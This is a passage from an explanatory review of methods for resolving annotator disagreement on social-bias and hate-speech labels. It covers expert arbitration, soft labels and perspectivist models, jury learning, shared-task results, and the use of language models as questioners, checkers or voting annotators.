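An arbitrator can also use knowledge that a vote would discard. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that people with relevant lived experience are rare on general crowdsourcing sites, so the majority will usually outvote them. In the earlier example, where only a fifth of annotators recognise a coded slur, a majority vote of three catches it 10.4% of the time. If any disagreement sends the post to an arbitrator who knows the slur, it is caught 48.8% of the time. In the remaining 51.2% of cases, none of the three annotators recognises the slur, so they agree and the post never reaches the arbitrator.

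Annotators can help identify posts that need an expert. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, groups that reached agreement were wrong more often when members thought the text required expertise. An "I don't know enough to judge this" button would let annotators send such posts to an arbitrator even when their labels match.

### The case against

The main risk of expert arbitration is that one person's bias becomes the final label. If Patton and colleagues had let one of their community experts decide every tweet, the share labelled aggressive would have been 13.4% or 20.3%, depending on whom they chose. Majority vote limits the influence of a single strict or lenient annotator, but arbitration has no such check. Because the same arbitrator decides many posts, their errors form a pattern that a model can learn.

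Experts also disagree with one another. Sheppard and colleagues' annotators, who had backgrounds in gender studies and linguistics, reached a kappa of only 0.47 on whether a passage was misogynistic. Their published totals imply that at least 718 of the 3,159 passages finally labelled misogynistic had only one vote for that label. With arbitration, the label would have depended on which specialist received the passage. In Singh and colleagues' film scripts, kappa was 0.71 for whether a line was biased but only 0.33 for whether it was "sensitive", a broader category that includes hateful and offensive remarks about a group.

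Researchers don't share one set of definitions either. Kirk and colleagues found clear inconsistencies in how earlier projects define sexism and misogyny. They say their own definition rests on a few cultural viewpoints, mainly Western and English-speaking, and that people can legitimately disagree about where sexism begins. An expert from another tradition might arbitrate just as carefully and reach different labels.

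An expert can explain what a line refers to without settling whether the line is biased. In one of the film scripts, a character says "2008 and its happened". Someone who knows American history will recognise this as a reference to Barack Obama's election as president. Singh and colleagues labelled the line as racial bias against Black Americans, citing the reference to Obama. But the surrounding dialogue expresses amazement that a Black man has won, and many readers would see no prejudice in the line.

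Many arbitrators aren't outsiders either. Vidgen and colleagues' experts had written the codebook, and half of the EDOS expert team co-wrote the paper. Like the facilitator who developed Guest and colleagues' categories, these experts aren't neutral about whether a category is well defined. If annotators keep disagreeing because a rule makes no sense, its author can settle every dispute in favour of the rule and never learn that it needs changing.

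Reference labels that experts produce will tend to favour people with the same training and assumptions, even where those assumptions are wrong. Scoring well against these labels is good evidence that someone can apply the project's definition, but weaker evidence that they recognise sexism better than the people who disagree.

### Which disputes to send to an expert

Arbitration works best when the expert can point to a rule or fact that would persuade a reasonable annotator who had missed it.

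| Dispute | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a patronising compliment fit the codebook's definition of sexism? | Someone who knows the codebook and the research behind it |
| What does an unfamiliar hashtag, slur or gesture mean? | Someone who knows the language or community |
| Is the author of an ironic post mocking women or employers? | Nobody, unless they can find more context |
| Would women who read the post feel demeaned? | No single expert; the team needs to ask a range of women |

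Arbitration is poorly suited to the last question, which is how a post affects people. A woman who has experienced discrimination in hiring can say how the Danish joke affects her, and can probably explain reactions that A, B and C hadn't considered. But neither she nor a social scientist can answer for all women, although the social scientist could design a survey to find out.

A dispute can contain more than one of these questions. If A and C disagree about the joke because only C knows the page is satirical, an expert on Danish social media can confirm that it is. If A then says the joke still makes light of discrimination, the expert's knowledge no longer helps. In a prescriptive project, the codebook's author could decide whether such satire counts as bias. In a descriptive project, A and C have both answered the question they were asked, so nobody needs to arbitrate.

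### Safeguards

Two experts should label disputed posts without seeing each other's answers or the annotators' votes. If each is right about 90% of yes-or-no disputes and they err independently, they will agree on 82% of the disputes, and almost 99% of their shared answers will be right. The other 18% need discussion or more context. Experts who trained together will share some errors, so it helps to choose people with different backgrounds. The team can also mix in some undisputed posts, which keeps the experts from assuming that every post is controversial and may reveal mistakes that all the annotators made.

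Having two experts label every dispute is expensive. One expert would need about 112 hours to label the 4,478 disputed tweets about East Asia at 40 items an hour, the average rate of Spinde and colleagues' annotators. A project that can't afford two experts for the full set could have both label a random sample of several hundred disputes. If they often disagree on the sample, neither should decide the rest alone.

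An expert who can't see the annotators' votes may overlook something an annotator noticed. One solution is to have experts record a first answer, then read the annotators' reasons and decide whether to change it. On the Danish joke, an expert who had chosen "misogynistic" would then see C's argument that the companies are the target. Storing both answers would show how often annotators' arguments change an expert's mind.

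Experts should also write a short reason for each decision, naming the codebook rule or fact it depends on. Annotators can use a reason such as "Ambiguous irony, but the topic meets another criterion for abuse" to label similar jokes, and can object if the expert has misread the rule. They can do neither with "Misogynistic, in my judgement". If an expert can't give a reason that others could check, expertise may not be able to settle the dispute.

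The team should keep the annotators' original labels alongside the expert's. Vidgen and colleagues published all 40,000 original labels, so other researchers can see which tweets the experts decided and test a different rule for resolving disagreements. Kirk and colleagues also published the individual votes for EDOS, which let Pandya and colleagues compare the expert labels with those of the majority and the minority.

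## When should a disagreement be left unresolved?

Voting, discussion and arbitration are all meant to produce a single label, but a team can also leave a disagreement unresolved. This makes most sense when nobody is wrong, as when A, B and C give their own views of the Danish joke for a descriptive project.

### The perspectivist case

Perspectivists believe that many disagreements about bias are of this kind. They argue that annotators aren't interchangeable because people interpret language through their own experience. On this view, using the majority label means presenting the opinion of the largest group on one panel as the truth. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that no program can satisfy everyone when people disagree about what counts as harassment, so developers should decide openly whose judgement the program follows.

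Majority labels can also contradict one another. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two posts that contain the same phrase. If most of one post's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the other's don't, the posts get opposite labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

Not all perspectivists want to keep every disagreement. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political texts, describes a weak form of perspectivism that takes differences between annotators into account but still produces one label, and a strong form that keeps the separate answers. The paper also treats some disagreement as resolvable, because a team can redesign a confusing task or, when the correct answer can be verified, give more weight to accurate annotators.

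### Whom does the majority label represent?

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) tested whether majority labels represent all annotators equally well. For eight yes-or-no tasks (one on hate speech, one on positive or negative sentiment and six on emotions), they calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same items.

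When labelling joy, most annotators matched the majority about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, and about a third of the 1,481 sentiment annotators agreed very little with the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been careless. Disgust is also rare in the data, which lowers kappa, and a few of the emotion annotators labelled fewer than 100 comments. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an annotator had a different perspective.

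Only the sentiment data allowed a comparison of social groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators 0.37. This gap was statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The reported test implies about 2,390 scores from 1,481 annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once. The study provides good evidence that majority labels fit some individuals badly, but only weakly supports the claim that social-bias labels neglect particular groups.

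### What a dataset can keep

A team that leaves a disagreement unresolved still has to decide how much of it to record.

| What the team publishes | Entry for the Danish joke |
|---|---|
| A third category | No consensus |
| A soft label | Misogynistic 0.67, not misogynistic 0.33 |
| Individual labels | A: yes; B: yes; C: no |
| Individual labels with background | The same, plus details such as each person's age and gender |

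With a "no consensus" category, users can see that the panel split, but not which way it leaned. A label such as "ambiguous", like Bell and colleagues' "Cannot say", is different because annotators can agree on it. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists a collection of 4,000 Spanish tweets whose annotators could choose "xenophobic", "non-xenophobic" or "ambiguous".

A soft label records the split but not who dissented. If C votes "no" on every ironic post, readers can see the pattern only in the individual labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish these labels, preferably anonymously, and to add information about annotators' backgrounds when they can do so responsibly. If developers publish only a majority label, readers can't recover the individual votes or calculate a soft label from them.

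The main risk is to privacy. Gordon and colleagues point out that a detail such as sexual orientation may matter for a varied panel, but an outsider could link it to a particular person. On a team of three, a job title might be enough to identify someone.

### One post, two losses

The choice of label affects what a model learns. During training, a formula called a loss measures how far each prediction is from the label, and the program adjusts the model to reduce it. A common choice is cross-entropy:

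loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here q is the label's probability for "misogynistic" and p is the model's. Suppose p is 0.6 for the Danish joke. The hard label, which is the majority's answer, sets q to 1, so the loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. The soft label sets q to two-thirds, so the loss is −[2/3 × ln(0.6) + 1/3 × ln(0.4)], or 0.65.

| Model's probability | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
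|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The loss at 0.6 is higher with the soft label because that label's loss can never fall below 0.64, not because the prediction is worse. More importantly, the hard label trains the model towards certainty, whereas the soft label trains it towards 0.67, above which the loss rises again. At 0.6, the hard label pushes the model upwards six times as strongly as the soft label does.

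A model trained on soft labels should therefore be less confident about posts like this one. It won't necessarily be more accurate, as the HateXplain results showed.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. A shared part of the model processes the text, and each annotator has a separate output trained only on the posts that person labelled. To label a new post, the outputs are combined by vote.

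They tested this on 27,665 posts from Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators. The model had an F1 score of 59.5 when predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels, and took barely longer to train. Separate models for each annotator took seven times as long to train and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

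The improvement came from fewer false alarms. When the model with separate outputs labeled a post hateful, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the older method, but it caught only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69%. A site whose priority is catching hate speech might prefer the older method. On the six emotions, the new model did better on two and worse on four. After the researchers removed annotators with few labels, it did better on four, but the differences were small.

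The vote-predicting model's clearest advantage was recognising posts that divide people. The spread of its predicted votes matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than an ordinary model's confidence did. The spread was also more than three times as large, on average, when the vote-predicting model labelled a post wrongly. A site could use this spread to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

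These models may be least reliable for the people perspectivists most want to represent. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several on hate speech and other abuse. Predictions were worse for annotators who often disagreed with others. Some of these annotators may have labelled carelessly, which would make their answers unpredictable for any model.

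Lowmanstone and colleagues found that annotators who had labelled a smaller share of a dataset were not significantly harder to predict. This is surprising because *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites earlier work in which too few labels made individual predictions unstable. Lowmanstone and colleagues only observed existing differences between annotators, so their result doesn't show what would happen if a team collected fewer labels from everyone. They advise developers who want better predictions to write guidelines that increase agreement, but this could raise scores by removing the dissent that perspectivists want to keep.

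### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the user of a model choose whose judgements it should simulate. Gordon and colleagues built their system from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's background and their earlier ratings.
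2. The user fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

The user can also see how many juries would have decided differently, and can reserve seats according to the subject of a post. For the Danish joke, the user might reserve half the seats for women. But the user could reserve seats for women whom employers had rejected only if the dataset recorded that experience.

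Demographic groups are a rough guide to people's opinions. On the scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about their groups reduced the average error to 0.81, and adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61. The members of a jury of six women and six men may therefore hold widely different opinions, even within each gender.

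Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data would imply, and they reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The comparison changed both the model and the jury, so the jurors' identities may not account for all of the reversals.

There was also no independent standard for judging whether the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues claim only that the procedure makes the choice of jurors explicit. They warn that a user could choose racist jurors, and that a company could blame a "jury" for its own decision. The simulated jurors also can't discuss the post or explain what the others have missed.

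### What systems can predict now

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, in which teams could predict each item's soft label, each annotator's answer, or both. The 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, included misogyny and hate speech. The four datasets in 2025 covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, and none was about social bias.

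Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The overall winner in both tasks used a large language model that saw examples of each annotator's earlier answers. The error rates for individual annotators varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Number of annotators | Best system | Always guessing the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

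Only the winner did significantly better than guessing on irony. The other dataset was easier partly because the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers, and the best systems used those explanations. A site that moderates new posts wouldn't have these explanations. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether a system could predict a new annotator's labels.

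The top three systems all built their soft labels from predictions for individual annotators. The winning system benefited greatly from annotators' earlier answers but hardly at all from demographic details, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tried a reasoning model without training it on the datasets. Averaging ten of its soft labels improved the results, but having a second model choose the best-reasoned answer did not.

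The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distances, which are 0 for a perfect prediction. For the irony data they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. If a model gives the Danish joke a 0.6 probability of being "misogynistic", it is about 0.07 too low on that label and about 0.07 too high on "not misogynistic", a distance of about 0.13.

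Competitions on bias now often score both hard and soft labels. In 2026, 122 teams entered EXIST, a competition on detecting sexism in memes and videos, and 523 of their 1,306 entries predicted soft labels. If six annotators split evenly on whether a meme is sexist, the organisers remove it from the hard-label test but keep it in the soft-label test with a value of 0.5.

### Stereotypes about immigrants in Spain

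*Overview of DETESTS-Dis at IberLEF 2024* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Pastells and colleagues, 2024) describes a social-bias dataset that keeps the disagreement among its annotators. It contains 12,111 Spanish texts about immigration, which are either sentences from comments on news articles or tweets responding to racist hoaxes. A linguist and two trained students decided whether each text contained a stereotype and, if so, whether it was implicit, as in "We will end up being a minority in our own country." The published data includes their individual labels, the majority label and a soft label.

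| Annotators who saw a stereotype | News comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,963 | 3,249 |
| One | 877 | 496 |
| Two | 178 | 359 |
| Three | 1,744 | 1,245 |

The annotators disagreed on 1,910 texts, or 16%. In the news comments, a lone annotator saw a stereotype almost five times as often as a lone annotator saw none. Random errors would produce a ratio of only about two and a half to one, because texts without stereotypes are about two and a half times as common as texts with them. One annotator may have had a lower threshold than the others, which anyone with the individual labels could check.

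Even these labels may not be fully independent, because the annotators met weekly with a senior researcher to discuss difficult cases. Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues report a kappa of 0.57 for stereotypes in the news comments, but kappa calculated from the votes in the table is about 0.76. The reported figure may come from a smaller sample, or the annotators may have changed some labels after the meetings. A team that publishes individual labels should say whether annotators chose them before or after discussion.

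The soft labels also depend on the formula used to calculate them. Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues used softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into probabilities. For a two-to-one vote, it gives 0.73 and 0.27 instead of the vote shares, 0.67 and 0.33. For a unanimous vote of three, it gives 0.95 instead of 1.

Rosso, Taulé and colleagues say in *FairTransNLP* that soft labels clearly improved the systems in EXIST and DETESTS-Dis. The scores they list can't confirm this, because hard-label and soft-label systems were measured in different ways.

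### Is bias a matter of opinion?

Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish personal offence from shared stereotypes, and think annotators can be wrong about bias. Researchers can catalogue a culture's stereotypes, and people often know a stereotype without believing it. Some people also have a motive to answer "not racist", because they agree with the statement and don't want to be called racist.

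If this is right, soft labels have a serious flaw, because they give every vote equal weight. On a claim that women need protecting, an annotator who sees nothing wrong would count as much as one who recognises the stereotype. A label of 0.67 would measure the share of the panel that recognised the sexism, and a model trained on it would learn to make an uncertain prediction about a clear case.

Cercas Curry and colleagues believe that people are best at recognising prejudice they have experienced, and cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. A minority with relevant experience may therefore deserve more weight than a majority without it, but a majority vote would overrule them. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience and letting others mark the items they lack the experience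 to judge.

Perspectivists can reply that somebody has to decide what the shared definition is. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that social norms have fuzzy borders and change over time. They also concede that members of a targeted group won't necessarily recognise every case of bias, and that a team may not know whom to recruit. If the team has deleted the dissenting labels, it can't later identify an annotator who dissented because they knew more than the others.

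The objection applies much more strongly to soft labels than to publishing individual votes, because a team can record a vote without giving it any weight.

### Practical objections

A moderator has to either remove a post or keep it, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that a site can keep the separate judgements and combine them only when it needs a decision. A site for children might hide anything above 0.3, while a political forum might set the threshold at 0.8. Both sites could use the same data, but the Danish joke, at 0.67, would be hidden only on the children's site. Someone still has to choose the threshold, because the soft label doesn't determine it. In a prescriptive project, a split vote also doesn't settle whether the post breaks the rule.

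Three votes are also very few for estimating what a population thinks. If two of three randomly chosen people call the joke misogynistic, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who would agree runs from 9% to 99%. Narrowing this to about ten points either way would take more than 80 annotators. Even ten can be too few. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the average rating of ten-person panels, accounting for who was on each panel reduced the error from 0.41 to 0.27.

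Estimating a split from only three votes is less of a problem for training than for testing. A majority label rests on the same three votes and rounds 0.67 up to 1. Random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from thousands of posts, but they remain in test scores. If a reply divides the population evenly and a model correctly predicts 0.5, its Manhattan distance from the votes of five people will still average 0.375. The winning score on irony in 2025 was 0.422, with about five annotators per item, so much of the remaining error may be impossible for any system to remove. It makes sense to add annotators to the test set first.

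Soft labels can preserve careless mistakes. Suppose three annotators each label 95% of clear-cut posts correctly and make independent errors. They would disagree on 14% of these posts because of mistakes alone, and each split would look like a real difference of opinion. Majority vote would leave the wrong label on only 0.7% of the posts.

The best reply is to correct the slips before calculating the soft labels. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the links between sentences, also warns that varied labels can come from misreadings. A second round of explanations, as in *VariErr NLI*, can help find such errors. A vote that the annotator can still explain, like C's on the Danish joke, should stay in the data.

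## Can a language model act as discussion partner or arbiter?

Meetings take time and suitable experts are hard to find, so some teams give part of the work to a large language model. A model can find posts whose labels people should check, ask annotators questions that prompt them to reconsider, or decide the final label itself. People still choose the label in the first two uses, but what the model writes can influence them.

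### Finding posts to check

A model can label a whole dataset cheaply, and the team can review the posts where the model's label differs from the annotators'. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a mismatch may mean that the human label is wrong, that the model broke the task's rules, or that it missed a nuance in its instructions. This check can reveal mistakes that a vote can't, such as a coded slur that all three annotators overlooked.

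Teams can also compare the labels of several models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a workflow in which models label texts using a draft codebook. Where they disagree, a model writes questions for experts and uses the answers to revise the codebook. In another version, experts edit revisions that a model proposes. In a third, experts label the disputed texts themselves and explain their choices.

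Comparing two models' labels exposes one model's mistakes only if the other doesn't repeat them. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used a second small model to check the first's labels on 898 conversations between programmers that people had already labelled toxic or not. The models disagreed on 87 conversations, but the first model was wrong on only four of these. The published figures imply that it made 78 mistakes in total and that the second model repeated 74 of them. Checking 87 conversations at random would have found about eight mistakes.

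Rahman and colleagues had more success with a small program trained on human labels to recognise conversations that the model tended to get wrong. The program used the model's scores for features such as rising tension and subtle criticism. It flagged 80 conversations, including 54 of the 78 that the model had got wrong.

They then applied the method to 124,757 new conversations. Two researchers reviewed the 1,874 that the program flagged, with the model's label and explanation visible, and changed 169 labels (9%). In the earlier test, 68% of the flagged labels had been wrong. Toxic conversations were much rarer in the new collection, which could explain the difference, but the reviewers may also have leaned towards the label they saw. Hiding the model's label until they had chosen their own would have prevented this.

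Finding disputed posts is the safest of the three uses for minority labels, as long as the team examines the disagreement. Munir and colleagues, in *The Consensus Trap*, criticise researchers who use disagreement mainly to guide further automation, without asking whether each item has a single correct answer.

### A questioner in place of a group

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, built a discussion partner from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They told it to use the Socratic method, questioning people's reasons until they confirmed or revised their view. The model had to stay impartial, write only two or three sentences at a time and avoid outside knowledge, so that it wouldn't give away answers.

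The researchers reused the two tasks from Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment on human discussion: spotting sarcasm, and judging whether a sentence expressed that someone had lived or died in a place. Each of 133 people went through these steps:

1. They labelled one text from each task and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed each label with the model, sending at least two messages per text.
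3. They could keep the label, change it or choose "not sure".

A session took about 20 minutes, and participants received $5. In the earlier experiment, people spent up to four hours on ten texts, partly because they had to wait for one another. Discussing with a model removes the waiting, but labelling and discussion still took almost eight minutes per text. At that rate, three annotators who each discussed 1,000 disputed posts would need about 385 hours in total.

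On 21 sentences with known answers, 64.8% of labels were correct after the dialogue with the model, compared with 48.9% in the human-discussion data. On the sarcasm task, which had no known answers, participants changed 6% of their labels after talking to the model, compared with 11% in the earlier data. This difference was not statistically significant.

The accuracy comparison is weak for several reasons. Schaekermann and colleagues had published their data seven years earlier, using workers from a different website. The figure of 48.9% includes labels that workers never discussed because they disagreed too little, which makes human discussion look less effective. The participants who used the model also started with higher accuracy, at 53.5% against 47.2%, and improved by eight correct labels out of 71. There was no group that explained its labels without a model, although Drapeau and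 colleagues' results suggest that giving reasons may help by itself.

The mix of sentences matters even more. This table shows the percentage of labels that were correct for each type of sentence:

| Correct answer | Before the model's questions | After | Before human discussion | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 69% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| Not expressed | 44% | 64% | 32% | 33% |

(The paper's own table seems to have its row and column headings swapped. Read as printed, it would mean that the correct answers changed during the experiment.)

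If both types of sentence counted equally, the model's group would finish at about 65% and the human-discussion group at about 64%. The 16-point lead therefore depends heavily on "not expressed" being the right answer for most of the labels. Anyone who always gave that answer would have scored 63% on the sentences discussed with the model.

### Can questions steer annotators?

The whole gain came from a shift towards "not expressed", and the model's mistakes may have caused part of that shift. Khadar and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrongly told participants that the sentence had to state the relationship explicitly. Some people changed their labels as a result, and one thanked the model for the clarification. The researchers say such errors were rare and that the model more often corrected misunderstandings. Still, wrong advice that moved people towards "not expressed" would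 have raised their scores on these sentences.

A question can also steer people without containing a mistake. In one chat, a participant called a review straightforward, and the model asked whether any part of it could be read as sarcastic. The participant found such a part and changed the label. The new label may have been better, but the model could also have asked someone who chose "sarcastic" whether the review might be sincere. If it asks only one of these questions, the labels will drift in one direction. On the Danish joke, a model could favour C's reading by asking A and B whether the companies might be the target, but never asking C whether women might be.

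A team could test whether the model's questions steer annotators towards its own label by recording that label before the chats. The test should include posts the model is known to have labelled wrongly, since annotators who move towards a correct label may have been persuaded by good reasons. If they also move towards the wrong labels, the questions are steering them. Asking every annotator the same questions about both readings of a post would reduce this risk.

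Confidence isn't a good measure of whether the dialogue helped. The share of labels that participants were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%, but the model's most common type of message approved the participant's label. Some participants complained that it accepted poor reasoning, and one said you could "steam roll the AI".

The effect on minority labels depends on who has to talk to the model and what they talk about. If only dissenters are sent to it, they have to do extra work for disagreeing. Khadar and colleagues suggest giving all annotators the same chance of a dialogue, or paying people for the extra time. They also warn that a model may push against views that are rare in its training data. But a conversation can also bring out such views. In *Activating the Annotator*, people who talked to a model about their own experience agreed with one another less afterwards.

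### Seeing the model's answer

Showing annotators a model's label creates a greater risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The annotators identified themes such as vaccine hesitancy in excerpts from community conversations, not social bias. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, shown as plain text, text marked as AI-generated, or highlighted answers.

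The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident and significantly changed which labels they chose. When Schroeder and colleagues tested the models against the assisted labels, the models' scores rose significantly. A team that lets annotators correct a model's labels and then tests the model against the corrected labels will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy.

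*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' biases about international conflicts, shows signs of the same problem. Its annotators had seen an earlier model's assessments. On the labels they corrected, GLM-4.7 agreed with the annotators slightly more than Claude did, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.33. According to the paper, this is consistent with Claude's agreement being inflated on the labels the annotators left unchanged. The gap is small, so this is weak evidence.

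*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how much agreement can rise when people see a model's reasons. It tests whether chatbots express or support stereotypes over several turns of conversation. GPT-4o mini writes the user's questions, based on a stereotype such as "women are emotional". It also labels each of the chatbot's replies biased or not biased and gives a short reason.

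To check these labels, three of the paper's authors labelled 125 replies separately, without seeing the model's answers. Each author then read the model's label and reason for the replies on which they had disagreed with it, and decided whether the model's label was acceptable.

| | Before seeing the model's label | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority matches the model | 79% | 97% |
| Kappa between the majority and the model | 0.31 | 0.91 |
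| All three people agree | 74% | 83% |

The first row implies that the majority accepted the model's label on about 22 of 26 disputed replies. Hida and colleagues use the review only to understand ambiguous cases, and say that this is not independent agreement because the annotators had seen the model's label and reasons.

The procedure also made a rise in agreement with the model almost inevitable, because the authors reconsidered only the replies on which they had disagreed with it. Calling a label "acceptable" is also a weaker judgement than choosing it. Agreement among the three people rose too, probably because they had all moved towards the model's answers.

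A team that treated the model's "acceptable" labels as final could miss bias that people had noticed. In one dialogue in the paper, the majority of human annotators labelled three of the five replies biased, but the model labelled only one biased. It would be safer to store each annotator's first label and then show them arguments for both labels, without revealing which one the model chose.

### Letting models vote

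Some teams take a majority vote among models. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used six models to label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election, with a separate yes-or-no question for each of five categories. On a sample of 1,000 posts, they compared the majority vote of every possible trio of models with that of three crowdworkers.

| Category | Kappa between two crowdworkers | Kappa between two models | Share of the crowd's "yes" labels that the models' vote also found |
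|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 64% |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 49% |

The figures are averages. Hate speech is the category closest to social bias, although its definition also covered false statements that damage someone's reputation. The models' vote missed more than a third of the posts that the crowd's majority called hate speech. The vote did best on speculation, partly because the models used that label often. Kappa between the models' majority and the crowd's was only 0.31 for speculation, compared with 0.62 for conspiracy.

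The crowd's labels aren't a reliable standard either. Crowdworkers often disagreed about hate speech, and those further to the political right were slightly more likely to label a post as hateful, so some of the models' "misses" may be the crowd's mistakes. The models' main advantage was cost. Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $8.97 per model, compared with an estimated $130 for one crowdworker.

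Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues conclude that having several language models vote makes the labels more robust, especially when the models come from different companies. But on hate speech, votes among three models had an average kappa of 0.43 with the crowd's labels, while GPT-4o alone had 0.46. Votes among five models agreed with the crowd slightly less than votes among three.

### Why more models may not help

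Models can agree because they share the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of their votes:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about two.

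Choosing more accurate models doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when the judges came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer that one of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Models could outvote a correct reading of a coded slur in the same way.

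### Can a model represent missing annotators?

A team might hope to restore minority views by telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tried this with small models that are now several generations old. They took about 136,000 labels from 8,472 people, gave a model each annotator's recorded characteristics, such as age, religion and sexuality, and had it label the same posts.

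The researchers compared annotators with and without a given characteristic on posts about a particular target. The two groups differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 comparisons (46%) among human annotators, but in only 65 (3.3%) among simulated ones. Where both showed a difference, the human and simulated differences were almost uncorrelated in strength and direction.

The model also had its own biases. When it played Christian annotators, for example, it consistently reported less hate against bisexual people than in other roles. Such a simulated panel would hide much of the disagreement among real people and add stereotypes about how they think.

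### How current are these results?

No published test seems to have used the flagship models of late 2026 to settle disputes over social-bias labels. One of the most recent tests on hate speech, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), used the smaller gpt-5-mini to label texts that other models had written. The model's labels matched 86.4% of the human labels. It labelled 748 texts "hate" that people had labelled "non-hate", and 270 texts "non-hate" that people had labelled "hate".

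As with human experts, a model's overall score is weak evidence of how well it would settle disputed posts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which didn't concern social bias, five people rated each turn of a conversation. A model giving yes-or-no answers matched their most common rating 80% of the time when three or four people agreed, but 75.5% when only two did. Part of the drop may be because the human rating is less certain when only two people share it.

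Newer models probably follow a codebook better and are less likely to misstate the task, as Claude 3 Haiku did. But they could also be more persuasive when wrong, and the evidence on shared errors gives no reason to expect a panel of them to be more varied. A good test would compare their decisions on disputed posts with those of an independent human panel and report how often the models chose the minority label when the panel did.
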